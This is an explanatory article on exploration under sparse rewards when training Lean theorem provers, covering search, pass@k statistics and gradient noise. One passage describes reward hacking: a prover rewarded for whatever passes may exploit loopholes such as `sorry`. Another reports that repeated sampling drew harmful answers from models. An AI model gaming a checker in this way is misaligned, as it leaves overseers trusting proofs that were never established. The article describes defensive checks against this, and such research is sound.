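# Exploration under sparse pass/fail rewards from formal proof checkers

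## How a proof checker grades a model's attempts

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Since about 2020, AI researchers have trained language models to write such proofs, using the checker's verdict as the main, and often the only, grade. This is ordinary trial and error on easy statements, but on hard ones the checker rejects nearly every attempt, and a bare rejection gives almost no information about how to improve. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward) call this a problem of exploration under sparse rewards, in which the model has to find a successful proof before it can learn from one.

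A formal proof is one kind of certificate, which is an output that a simple program can check to confirm a claim. The user has to trust the checker and the wording of the claim, but not the model that produced the certificate. This is useful because language models can produce convincing arguments that are wrong, and some proofs are too long for anyone to read.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, far more than a human could check. A day later, two organisations that support the formal language Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after runs with several independent checkers,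 according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which have to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier must be guaranteed to reject wrong answers from every possible prover, while the model's ability to convince it is only an average over some range of inputs. A bad model therefore fails often but doesn't get false theorems accepted.

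### A short proof in Lean

Most current neural provers work in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean user states a theorem and then builds the proof with tactics. A tactic is a command in a proof script that either closes the current goal or turns it into simpler goals, called subgoals. The proof state consists of the available hypotheses and the goals still open.

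Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate this with a small fact about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. In the older Lean 3 syntax that they use, with comments added after the dashes, the proof looks like this:

```
example (m n k : ℕ) (h₀ : n ≤ m) :   -- h₀ names the hypothesis
    n + k ≤ m + k :=                 -- the goal
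begin
  induction k,                       -- splits the goal in two
  { exact h₀ },                      -- closes the case k = 0
  { rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff,         -- removes "+ 1" from both sides
    exact k_ih }                     -- closes what remains
end
```

The proof state begins with the hypothesis h₀ and a single goal. The tactic `induction k` replaces that goal with two subgoals. The first is the case k = 0, which reads n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Adding zero changes nothing, so `exact h₀` closes it. The second is the induction step, where the prover may assume n + k ≤ m + k (Lean names this hypothesis `k_ih`) and must show n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1. The tactic `rw` rewrites this goal using a library theorem that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. The goal is now the induction hypothesis, so `exact k_ih` closes it. No goals remain, so the script is complete.

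Tactics are programs, some of them large, and they can have bugs. As they run, they build a proof term, which encodes the entire argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a separate program called the kernel checks that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in that logic. Because of this separate check, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message and cannot cause an incorrect proof, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*.

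### Rejected steps and dead ends

Suppose a model opens the same proof with `exact h₀`. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* defines `exact` as closing a goal only if the supplied fact matches the goal. Here h₀ gives n ≤ m and the goal is n + k ≤ m + k, so Lean immediately rejects the tactic with an error, and the mistake wastes little work.

Suppose the model opens with `exfalso`, which replaces the current goal with `False`. Lean accepts this step because a proof of `False` would prove any statement, including the original one. But the hypothesis n ≤ m involves no contradiction, so `False` can't be proved here. Imperial College London's *exfalso*, a teaching page for Lean users, warns of this outcome.

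Less obvious versions of the error look like normal mathematics. A common way to prove an inequality is to go through a middle term. If the model picks n as the middle term when proving n + k ≤ m + k, the subgoals are n + k ≤ n and n ≤ m + k. Lean accepts this step because the two subgoals together imply the goal, but n + k ≤ n is false whenever k is greater than zero.

Lample and colleagues report that provers often generate tactics of this kind and then waste much of their search on the subgoals. They contrast this with chess and Go, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game and exploring it can still be informative. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe the distinction as one between soundness and completeness. A tactic without errors is a locally sound step, but only the whole sequence of tactics can show that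 the proof is complete.

### What acceptance covers

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The kernel checks only the first, so it accepts a model's valid proof even if somebody formalized the statement wrongly.

Lean users write the keyword `sorry` where a proof is still missing. Lean treats it as an axiom, so a theorem that uses an unfinished lemma can look proved until someone lists the axioms it depends on. The same page classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code, and for high-risk cases it recommends building the proof in a sandbox and replaying it through the kernel outside the sandbox.

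Such gaps matter more in training than in everyday use, because a model rewarded for whatever passes is also rewarded for exploiting a loophole. Designers of provers therefore add their own checks. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an open proof-search program that filters out `sorry` before running a tactic. The program also replays each finished proof from the original statement and validates it again, because a search can mark a theorem as solved when a tactic has only deferred an obligation.

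### Statement in, verdict out

The model receives a statement and returns an attempt Y. In Kim and Yun's notation, the score is g(Y) = 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and g(Y) = 0 if it does not. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this kind of binary signal on completed proofs as typical of the field.

The success probability, p, is the chance that the checker accepts one attempt by the current model at a given statement. It is also the model's average reward on that statement. Because p depends on the model as well as the statement, training can raise it. When p is very small, almost every attempt scores 0, and a proof that fails on its last line gets the same score as gibberish.

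AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, instead gives a reward of −1 for each tactic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes each proof attempt as an episode in a game, where the proof state is the position and a tactic is a move. The episode ends when the proof is verified or the budget runs out. If a proof splits into independent subgoals, only the longest branch counts towards the return. The induction proof above has four tactics, but its longest branch has three (`induction`, `rw`, `exact`), so its return is −3. This scheme favours short proofs and subgoals of balanced difficulty. It does not reward partial progress, since a failed episode keeps accumulating −1s whichever tactics the model tries.

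### Whole proofs and single tactics

Models attempt proofs in one of two formats. In whole-proof generation, used by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, the model writes the entire script and Lean checks it afterwards. In step-by-step proving, used by GPT-f (OpenAI's early prover), HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof, the model sees the current proof state and proposes one tactic, Lean runs it, and the model continues from the resulting state.

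A step-by-step prover doesn't have to predict what a tactic will do, because Lean computes the new goals. The prover usually tries several tactics at each state, which produces a tree, and a search algorithm decides where to continue. Only one tactic at each state has to work, but the prover must then prove all of the subgoals it creates. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, lists reusability and exploration as the strengths of this approach. The search can try many continuations from a state it has already reached, whereas a whole-proof model that goes wrong on line five normally starts again from line one. However, the step-by-step model and the checker must exchange messages constantly. Whole-proof models avoid most of this communication, and some replace the explicit search with reasoning in ordinary language between the formal lines.

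Both formats need a policy, which is the model in its role of proposing the next tactic or a whole proof. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over possible outputs, given the statement or the proof state. Search-based provers usually add a value function, a learned estimate of how provable a proof state is or of how many steps remain. Its exact target differs between systems:

| System | What the value function estimates |
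|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | the probability that the model can prove the goal |
| OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-f | the size of the remaining proof, in 11 buckets, one of which stands for "no proof found" |
| AlphaProof | minus the number of tactics in the longest remaining branch |

The `exfalso` mistake shows why such an estimate is useful. Lean reports no error, so a search guided by Lean alone would keep trying to prove `False`. A good value function would give that state a very low score, and the search would try other states instead.

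Researchers in this field usually report results as pass@k, the share of statements for which the checker accepts at least one of k attempts. For example, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports pass rates for a version of GPT-f on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems. Before the main round of training, the model proved 28.5% of the 244 validation problems at pass@1 and 35.5% at pass@8.

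The same value of k can represent different amounts of effort because systems define an attempt differently. A whole-proof model generates one piece of text per attempt, whereas each attempt in Polu and colleagues' setup is an entire search that expands up to 512 proof states with 8 sampled tactics each, or as many as 4,096 tactics.

This makes it hard to say which format is better. Kim and Yun report that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 48.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 whole proofs per problem, and 55.0% with a tree search limited to 3,200 expansions. The two budgets are in different units, so the improvement could come from the format, extra work, or both. Among recent small models, the order is reversed. Wang and colleagues report 79.9% at pass@32 for their own 1.7-billion-parameter step-by-step prover, against 86.1% for Pythagoras-Prover, a 4-billion-parameter whole-proof model.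 They caution that the published budgets differ here too, and so do the model sizes.

### Two difficulties that board games do not have

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games such as Go and chess, where a program can also tell who has won. Polu and colleagues give two reasons why the same method does not carry over to formal proofs.

In formal theorem proving, the set of possible actions is infinite. A Go program can list its legal moves, but no program can list every tactic, because a tactic is a string of text that may contain any mathematical expression. The model has to sample tactics instead, and often it has to invent the expressions in them, such as a middle term for an inequality, a number that witnesses a claim of the form "there exists an x", or a lemma to prove along the way. Lample and colleagues add that if every sampled tactic fails at some goal, the failures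 don't indicate which other tactics would be worth sampling.

The other difficulty is the lack of an opponent. A game-playing program can train against itself, and because its opponent is always about as strong as it is, it keeps getting games that it can win or lose. A prover is given a fixed statement, and if that statement is too hard, Polu and colleagues see no obvious way to make the setup produce easier ones to practise on first. Hubert and colleagues ran into a related problem with AlphaProof. All positions in a board game can be reached from one starting position, but no single statement leads to the rest of mathematics, so the training needs a large and varied stock of problems from outside. The two difficulties make each other worse because the infinite choice of tactics keeps p low on hard statements, and no evenly matched opponent supplies statements on which p is higher.

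Researchers have tried several methods for exploring under sparse rewards. Best-of-n filtering draws many attempts and keeps the ones that the checker accepts. Expert iteration also trains the model on the accepted proofs, then repeats the cycle with the improved model. Policy-gradient training adjusts the model's probabilities directly from the rewards, and researchers disagree about whether this finds new proofs or mostly makes the model more reliable at proofs it could already find. Tree search explores different tactics within a single attempt. Other methods give partial credit for rejected attempts, or choose statements that are neither hopeless nor trivial for the current model. Test-time reinforcement learning trains the model further after it receives a target problem, using that problem and generated variants of it. The amount of computing time needed to find accepted proofs differs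 enormously between these methods.

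## Why rare success starves learning, and where the first accepted proofs come from

How long a model takes to produce its first accepted proof depends on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose the model makes n independent attempts at one statement and does not change between them. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Averaging this chance over a set of statements gives the expected pass@n.

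W is the average number of attempts needed to get a first success. The model always makes one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p. A failure leaves the model unchanged, so the average number of further attempts is again W. Therefore W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

Here are the results for p = 0.0001, or one success in 10,000 attempts on average:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
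|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3% |
| 8,192 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.0001 of passing the checker, the first accepted proof takes 10,000 attempts on average, but the model still has a 37% chance of having none after that many. For small p, a 95% chance of at least one accepted proof takes about 3/p attempts. If the checker rejects 30,000 attempts in a row, p is probably below about 0.0001, but the statement may still have a proof.

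These formulas apply to one statement at a time. An average p of 0.0001 over a large set could mean that every statement is hard but possible. It could also mean that one statement in 10,000 is trivial and the model has no chance at the others, in which case extra attempts would not prove any more statements.

### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures the uncertainty in a pass/fail result by its entropy, in bits:

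H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training with pass/fail rewards, shows that the entropy of a verdict is highest when the model's pass rate p is 1/2. The derivative of the entropy, log₂((1 − p)/p), is zero only at that point, and the second derivative is negative everywhere. A verdict provides one bit of information at p = 1/2, about 0.81 bits when the model succeeds on two attempts in eight, and 0.54 bits at one in eight.

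At p = 0.0001, a verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average, so nearly 700 verdicts supply as much information as one at p = 1/2. Most of that information comes from the rare acceptances. An acceptance carries log₂(1/p), or about 13 bits, while a rejection carries about 0.00014 bits because it was almost certain. Entropy is an upper limit on what a model can learn from the verdicts, and a training method may use only part of it.

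### Why p collapses with length

Suppose a proof takes L steps and the model gets each step right with probability q. The chance of getting the first two right is q × q, and the chance of getting all of them right is

p = q^L

With q = 0.5 and L = 14, p is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. A model with q = 0.9 would finish the same proof 23% of the time, but its chance of finishing an 88-step proof is also below one in 10,000. If training raises q from 0.5 to 0.6, the model becomes about 13 times more likely to complete a 14-step proof.

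The formula holds only if L is fixed, q is the same at every step regardless of earlier steps, and a single wrong step makes the attempt fail. Real proofs meet none of these conditions. A theorem usually has many proofs of different lengths, and some useless tactics leave the goal provable.

Steps within one attempt also tend to succeed or fail together. A model might pick a good plan in half of its attempts and a bad plan in the other half, with q, the chance of getting each step right, at 0.9 for a good plan and 0.1 for a bad one. The average q is still 0.5, but the model completes a 14-step proof about 11% of the time, nearly 2,000 times as often as the simple formula predicts. So q^L is a poor forecast for any particular prover. The exponential decline is more robust, since even this model's success rate falls by a tenth with each extra step.

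*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) likewise notes that, for text in general, a model guessing uniformly at random has a probability of producing a correct response that falls exponentially with the response's length. Tree search partly avoids this drop because it can retry a single step.

### The learning signal when successes are rare

Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) in the direction that increases its expected reward. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected reward is p, the probability of acceptance, so this direction is the gradient of p, written ∇p.

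Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes attempt y, and let g(y) be the checker's verdict, 0 or 1. Then p is the sum of π(y)g(y) over all possible attempts. Let S(y) = ∇ log π(y), which is the change in the parameters that most rapidly raises the log-probability of y. The derivation takes three lines:

```
∇p = Σ g(y) ∇π(y)
   = Σ π(y) g(y) S(y)                        since ∇π(y) = π(y) S(y)
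   = p × (average of S over accepted attempts)
```

The last line holds because rejected attempts have g(y) = 0 and drop out of the sum, while the accepted ones have total probability p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for log p, whose gradient is the average of S over successes, without the factor p.

The factor p makes the gradient small, but the trainer can easily correct for that alone by taking larger steps. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that a model that starts imitating its own successes follows exactly the policy gradient, divided by its success rate.

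Noise is the harder problem. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible attempts, so the standard estimator, called REINFORCE, samples n attempts and averages g(Y)S(Y) over them. Consider one coordinate of the gradient, and let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of S in that coordinate among accepted attempts. The estimate then has the following properties:

```
mean            = p m
variance        = (p/n) (σ² + (1 − p) m²)
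relative noise  = standard deviation / |mean|
                = √( (1 − p + σ²/m²) / (pn) )
```

When p is small, the numerator barely changes with p, so the relative noise is roughly a constant divided by √(pn), where pn is the expected number of accepted attempts. The precision of the gradient therefore depends on how many successes the model has found, and rejected attempts contribute almost nothing to it.

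If p = 0.0001, as before, and all accepted attempts point in the same direction (σ = 0, the best case), the noise with 32 attempts is about 18 times the size of the gradient. With 8,192 attempts it is still slightly larger than the gradient, and reducing it to 10% of the gradient takes a million attempts. About 99.7% of batches of 32 contain no success and produce an estimate of exactly zero. The estimate is still correct on average because the remaining batches, which usually contain one success, produce estimates about 300 times too large.

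A larger step size doesn't help, since it magnifies the noise along with the signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the update by the number of accepted attempts instead of the total number of attempts, which gives hard statements more weight in training. The update is still zero if the checker accepts none of the attempts.

Many current methods subtract the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward, so a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to the policy gradient. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason with code, derives an upper limit on the squared size of the update. The limit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2. At p = 0.0001 it is 2,500 times smaller than at its peak.

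When p = 0, every estimate is zero, whatever the batch size. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string a nonzero probability, so p is exactly zero only if the statement has no proof within the length limit. But if p is one in a trillion, the model will almost certainly find no proof in any practical number of attempts. It can then improve on that statement only by learning from other sources, such as proofs of easier statements.

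### Evidence that training needs a start

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured how much success reinforcement learning needs in a small puzzle world. They trained language models from scratch on games by a player that follows the rules of probability exactly, so the researchers always knew the correct action. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome. When the right action was rare, the model in each run learned it either everywhere or not at all.

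The expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action would win, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off. About 35 such groups gave a run even odds of taking off. The same count worked for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, but changes to the model or the training method moved the threshold.

If the threshold were also 35 for a prover with p = 0.0001, a run with groups of 32 would need about 11,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. There is no reason to expect the same threshold in Lean, where the models are far larger and the tasks are less uniform. The more general finding, that the number of groups with a success mattered, agrees with the noise calculation above.

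*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests more directly how the starting model affects learning. Some models first learned a target quotation through supervised training (training on examples of the desired output), then quickly learned to maximise a sparse reward for producing it. Versions that gave the quotation too little probability, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, failed completely.

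Theorists use "coverage" to mean the extent to which a model already gives good responses some probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that coverage sets a minimum running time for every algorithm that can interact with a language model only by sampling from it, even though such an algorithm can learn from little data without coverage. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* shows that if the starting model is not much better than random guessing, any training algorithm that sees only final verdicts may need exponentially many of them to improve significantly. Both results describe worst cases, and a real prover may do better because theorems resemble one another. Still, the results explain why researchers rarely begin reinforcement learning with an untrained model.

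### Pre-training and imitation

The usual way to lift p above zero is to train the model on text that people have written. Hubert and colleagues did this in two stages before AlphaProof began any reinforcement learning. They first pre-trained its network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a human used there, taken from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. The network learned Lean's syntax, typical human tactics and a first estimate of how difficult a proof state is from these pairs. The main reinforcement learning run started from the resulting model.

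Imitation avoids the problem of rare success because the model doesn't have to finish a proof to learn from it. A human proof with 20 tactics provides 20 training examples, and the model receives a correction on each, even if it has almost no chance of completing the proof itself. In the formula above, imitation raises q directly, and a modest increase in q can raise p by a large factor.

Its weakness is that the training examples come from states that competent humans reached. After an unusual choice, a model may land in a state unlike anything in Mathlib, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) discusses this as a general problem in imitation learning, where errors compound unless the learner also trains on states it reached itself. The supply of human proofs is also limited, especially for the kinds of statement nobody has formalized.

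### Generating problems together with their certificates

A program can also create new examples by generating a certificate first and then constructing a problem that the certificate solves. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call this backward data generation and illustrate it with a task from cryptography.

Some cryptographic systems need a large prime number P along with the prime factors of P − 1. Factoring P − 1 is hard in general, so finding this certificate for a given P may be infeasible. A program can easily work backwards by choosing some primes, multiplying them, adding 1, and testing whether the result is prime. With 2, 3 and 7, for example, the result is 42 + 1 = 43, which is prime, so the program stores 43 with the certificate (2, 3, 7). With 2 and 7 the result is 15, which is not prime, so the program discards it and tries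 again. Primes are common enough that the program will probably need only a few tries.

For theorem provers, Polu and colleagues similarly used a generator of synthetic inequalities. But all such generators produce the problems that are easy to construct, which may differ from the ones people want to solve. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn patterns in how the problems were constructed instead of reasoning that carries over to other problems.

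### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues also introduced the self-proving models mentioned earlier, which must prove to a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. It gives a general mathematical treatment of learning from a verifier's verdicts and compares training that starts with accepted proofs to training in which the model must find them.

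The central quantity is verifiability, the probability that the model answers a random input and the verifier then accepts its proof. This is p averaged over the inputs. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. A proof checker's kernel is the simplest case, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier sends nothing back.

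Transcript Learning requires accepted transcripts, which are records of exchanges that ended with the verifier's approval. For each transcript, the algorithm computes the probability that the current model assigns to each of the prover's tokens, then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more likely. Amit and colleagues prove that the average adjustment follows the gradient of "agreement", the probability that the model reproduces the supplied transcript. Agreement can't exceed verifiability, because the model convinces the verifier whenever it reproduces an accepted transcript.

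They also prove that the method reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after 4C²B²R²/ε² samples. Here C is the number of tokens the prover sends, B limits the size of the parameters of some near-perfect model, and R limits how sharply the token log-probabilities change with the parameters. The theorem does not require a minimum starting acceptance rate. Doubling the length of the proof quadruples the bound, which is mild compared with squaring the already small probability q^L.

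However, the theorem assumes that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold for deep networks in general. The assumption also removes much of the difficulty, because a concave function that rises from near 0 to near 1 within a distance B must start with a slope of roughly 1/B or more. This excludes the nearly flat region where a weak model normally begins. In addition, agreement can get close to 1 only if the transcripts almost always contain the same proof for the same input, but most theorems have many proofs.

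Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no transcripts. The model generates its own answer and proof, the verifier checks them, and the algorithm updates the parameters only if the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update equals the gradient of verifiability, which is the policy-gradient identity derived above. They state that the initial verifiability must be "bounded away from 0" and suggest using Transcript Learning to achieve this before starting RLVF. They do not establish when RLVF converges, and leave that to future work.

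### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers up to 10,000, a problem with very short certificates. To prove that y is the GCD of a and b, the model supplies two more integers, u and v. The verifier checks that ua + vb = y and that y divides both a and b.

For 212 and 159, the GCD is 53 and the certificate is (1, −1), because 212 − 159 = 53 and 53 divides both numbers. The check is sound because every common divisor of a and b also divides ua + vb. If that sum equals y, no common divisor can be larger than y, so if y also divides both a and b, it is their GCD. A model that answered 51 would fail the check with any certificate.

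They trained a small GPT-style model with 6.3 million parameters and evaluated it on 1,000 new pairs of integers:

| Training | Correct GCD | Correct GCD with accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained with Transcript Learning nearly always gave the correct answer but proved it only about three times in five. Annotated Transcript Learning closed most of the gap by adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for computing GCDs, before the certificate. The verifier never sees these steps. They make the output longer, but each number follows more easily from the ones before, so the gain in q outweighs the increase in L.

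The annotations covered only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed cutoff. If the models had learned only to carry out those steps, they would have failed on every pair that needs more steps. The models did better than this at every cutoff that Amit and colleagues tried.

RLVF improved the model without further transcripts, but slowly. Its single run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas the runs that varied the number of annotated steps took about 75 minutes each. The paper is inconsistent about where the RLVF run began. The results table presents it as an improvement on the 60.3% model, but the text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and the training curve's caption gives a starting point of 48%.

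By any of these figures, the verifier was already accepting at least 40% of attempts when RLVF began. The experiment shows that reinforcement can raise a moderate acceptance rate, but it doesn't test the case of p = 0.0001. Success may also vary widely between inputs, since a verifiability of 40% could mean that the model succeeds 40% of the time on every pair, or always on 40% of pairs and never on the rest. Accepted transcripts were also easy to generate, because Euclid's algorithm produces a certificate for any pair of integers, whereas no comparable algorithm can supply proofs for hard theorems.

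## Best-of-n filtering: sampling many proofs and keeping the accepted ones

The simplest way to find a rare proof is to make many attempts without changing the model. Best-of-n filtering works as follows:

1. Give the model a formal statement and sample n attempts independently.
2. Run the proof checker on each attempt.
3. Keep the accepted attempts and discard the rest.

Sampling can stop at the first accepted proof if the goal is only to prove the theorem, but researchers collecting training data for expert iteration run all n attempts and keep every accepted proof.

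In other areas of machine learning, "best-of-n" usually means that a second model, called a reward model, scores the n outputs and the user takes the highest-scoring one. A sound proof checker makes this ranking unnecessary, because one accepted proof is enough to prove the statement even if every other attempt fails.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how well repeated sampling works without a proof checker. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition problems written in ordinary language. The model gave the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples, and on 98.44% with 10,000. To select an answer from the samples, they tried majority voting, a reward model, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was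 from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting can't find a rare correct answer, because it picks the most common one. In Lean, the checker identifies correct proofs, so every problem with a correct sample counts as solved.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each statement and record whether any succeeded. This is noisy, so researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, N, and estimate pass@k from all of them. If the checker accepts s of the N attempts at a statement, the standard estimate for that statement is

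```
1 − choose(N − s, k) / choose(N, k)
```

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. Brown and colleagues average this estimate over the problems in a benchmark.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a statement, the checker accepts only the last, and we want to estimate pass@2. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts leave out the accepted one, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. If the checker accepts none of four attempts at a second statement, its estimate is 0, and the average over the two statements is 25%.

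The estimate is unbiased because any k of the N attempts are independent, so each group of k contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups reduces the noise without changing the expected value. Substituting the observed success rate of 1/4 for p gives 1 − 0.75² = 44%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, random errors in the success rate inflate the average estimated chance of failure.

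If all N attempts fail, the estimator returns 0 for every k up to N, even though the true success probability p might be only slightly below 1/N.

### Why benchmark curves rise slowly

For a single statement, the chance that k sampled proofs all fail falls exponentially with k. But the share of a whole benchmark that is proved usually rises slowly over several orders of magnitude of k, because a benchmark mixes statements of very different difficulty.

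In an invented benchmark, p is 0.5 for 70% of the statements, 0.01 for 10%, 0.0001 for another 10%, and 0.000001 for the last 10%. The pass rate is about 71% after 10 attempts per statement, 81% after 1,000, and 91% after 100,000. Each of these hundredfold increases adds ten points because it is enough to solve most of one more group. At any point along the way, most statements are either already solved or very unlikely to be solved without many more attempts.

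Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the pass rate often follows a power law, a k^b, with fitted constants a and b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the power law comes from. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose chance p of being solved in one attempt is below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(c − 1) for some positive c, integrating from 0 to 1/k gives a share of unsolved problems proportional to k^(−c). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, that if the share of unsolved problems follows such a power law, the density near zero must have this shape.

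With exponent b, halving the number of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at b = 1, four times as many at b = 0.5 and 32 times as many at b = 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from AI systems. Failure rates on individual problems followed exponential curves, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was a Llama model that gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the sampling budget. It had no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

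None of these data were Lean proofs. Brown and colleagues also tested a Lean task, with 10,000 attempts at each of 130 miniF2F statements. The pass rate rose smoothly there too, but the power law fitted it noticeably worse than the other tasks. A real formal benchmark may also contain false statements, for which p is exactly 0, and these keep the pass rate below 100% however many proofs are sampled.

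Sampling also fails when a model lacks the skill. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts each.

### Results from recent Lean provers

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) and *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) report pass rates for whole-proof models on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. Both papers use the same corrected version of the benchmark, the same Lean version and a limit of 30,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without revising failed proofs. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

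| Attempts per problem | Goedel 32B | Goedel 8B | Pythagoras 32B | Pythagoras 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| 128 | 90.5 | 86.5 | – | – |
| 512 | 91.6 | 87.4 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| 2,048 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 89.8 |
| 4,096 | 92.2 | 89.3 | – | – |
| 8,192 | 92.2 | 90.2 | – | – |

The larger Goedel model gained 4.1 points, or ten problems, from 256 times as many attempts. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 attempts, did not raise the score. By the 3/p rule from the previous section, p is probably below 0.0004 for most of the about 19 problems that remained unsolved. Each problem counts for 0.4 points here, so small differences in the table mean little.

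Extra attempts help more on PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalized problems from a university competition. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of them with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048, which left 579 unsolved. The total nearly doubled, whereas the same increase in attempts added only about three points on miniF2F. A harder benchmark has more statements with small but usable p, which repeated sampling can solve.

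### Temperature and duplicate attempts

Repeated sampling only works if the attempts differ. The usual way to vary them is to adjust the sampling temperature, T, which changes how often the model picks less likely tokens. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature T = 1, they have 98.8% and 1.2% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so all n attempts are identical. A high temperature makes unusual ideas more likely, but it also makes an error more likely at every token where the most likely choice was right, and a long proof has many such tokens.

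The best sampling temperature depends on the task. Brown and colleagues used 0.5 for Lean proofs. For software repair, they tried four values between 1.0 and 1.8 on a sample of problems and chose 1.6. They relied on temperature alone to vary the attempts, and suggest combining it with higher-level variation, such as the different descriptive tags that the programming system AlphaCode puts in its prompts.

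Independent attempts are wasteful because earlier failures don't affect later attempts. If the model has a 90% chance of writing one particular wrong proof, about 90% of the attempts will produce that proof and get the same rejection. Preventing the model from writing it again would make every other proof ten times as likely, including the correct ones. Storing old verdicts saves only the repeated checking, since the model still has to generate each copy.

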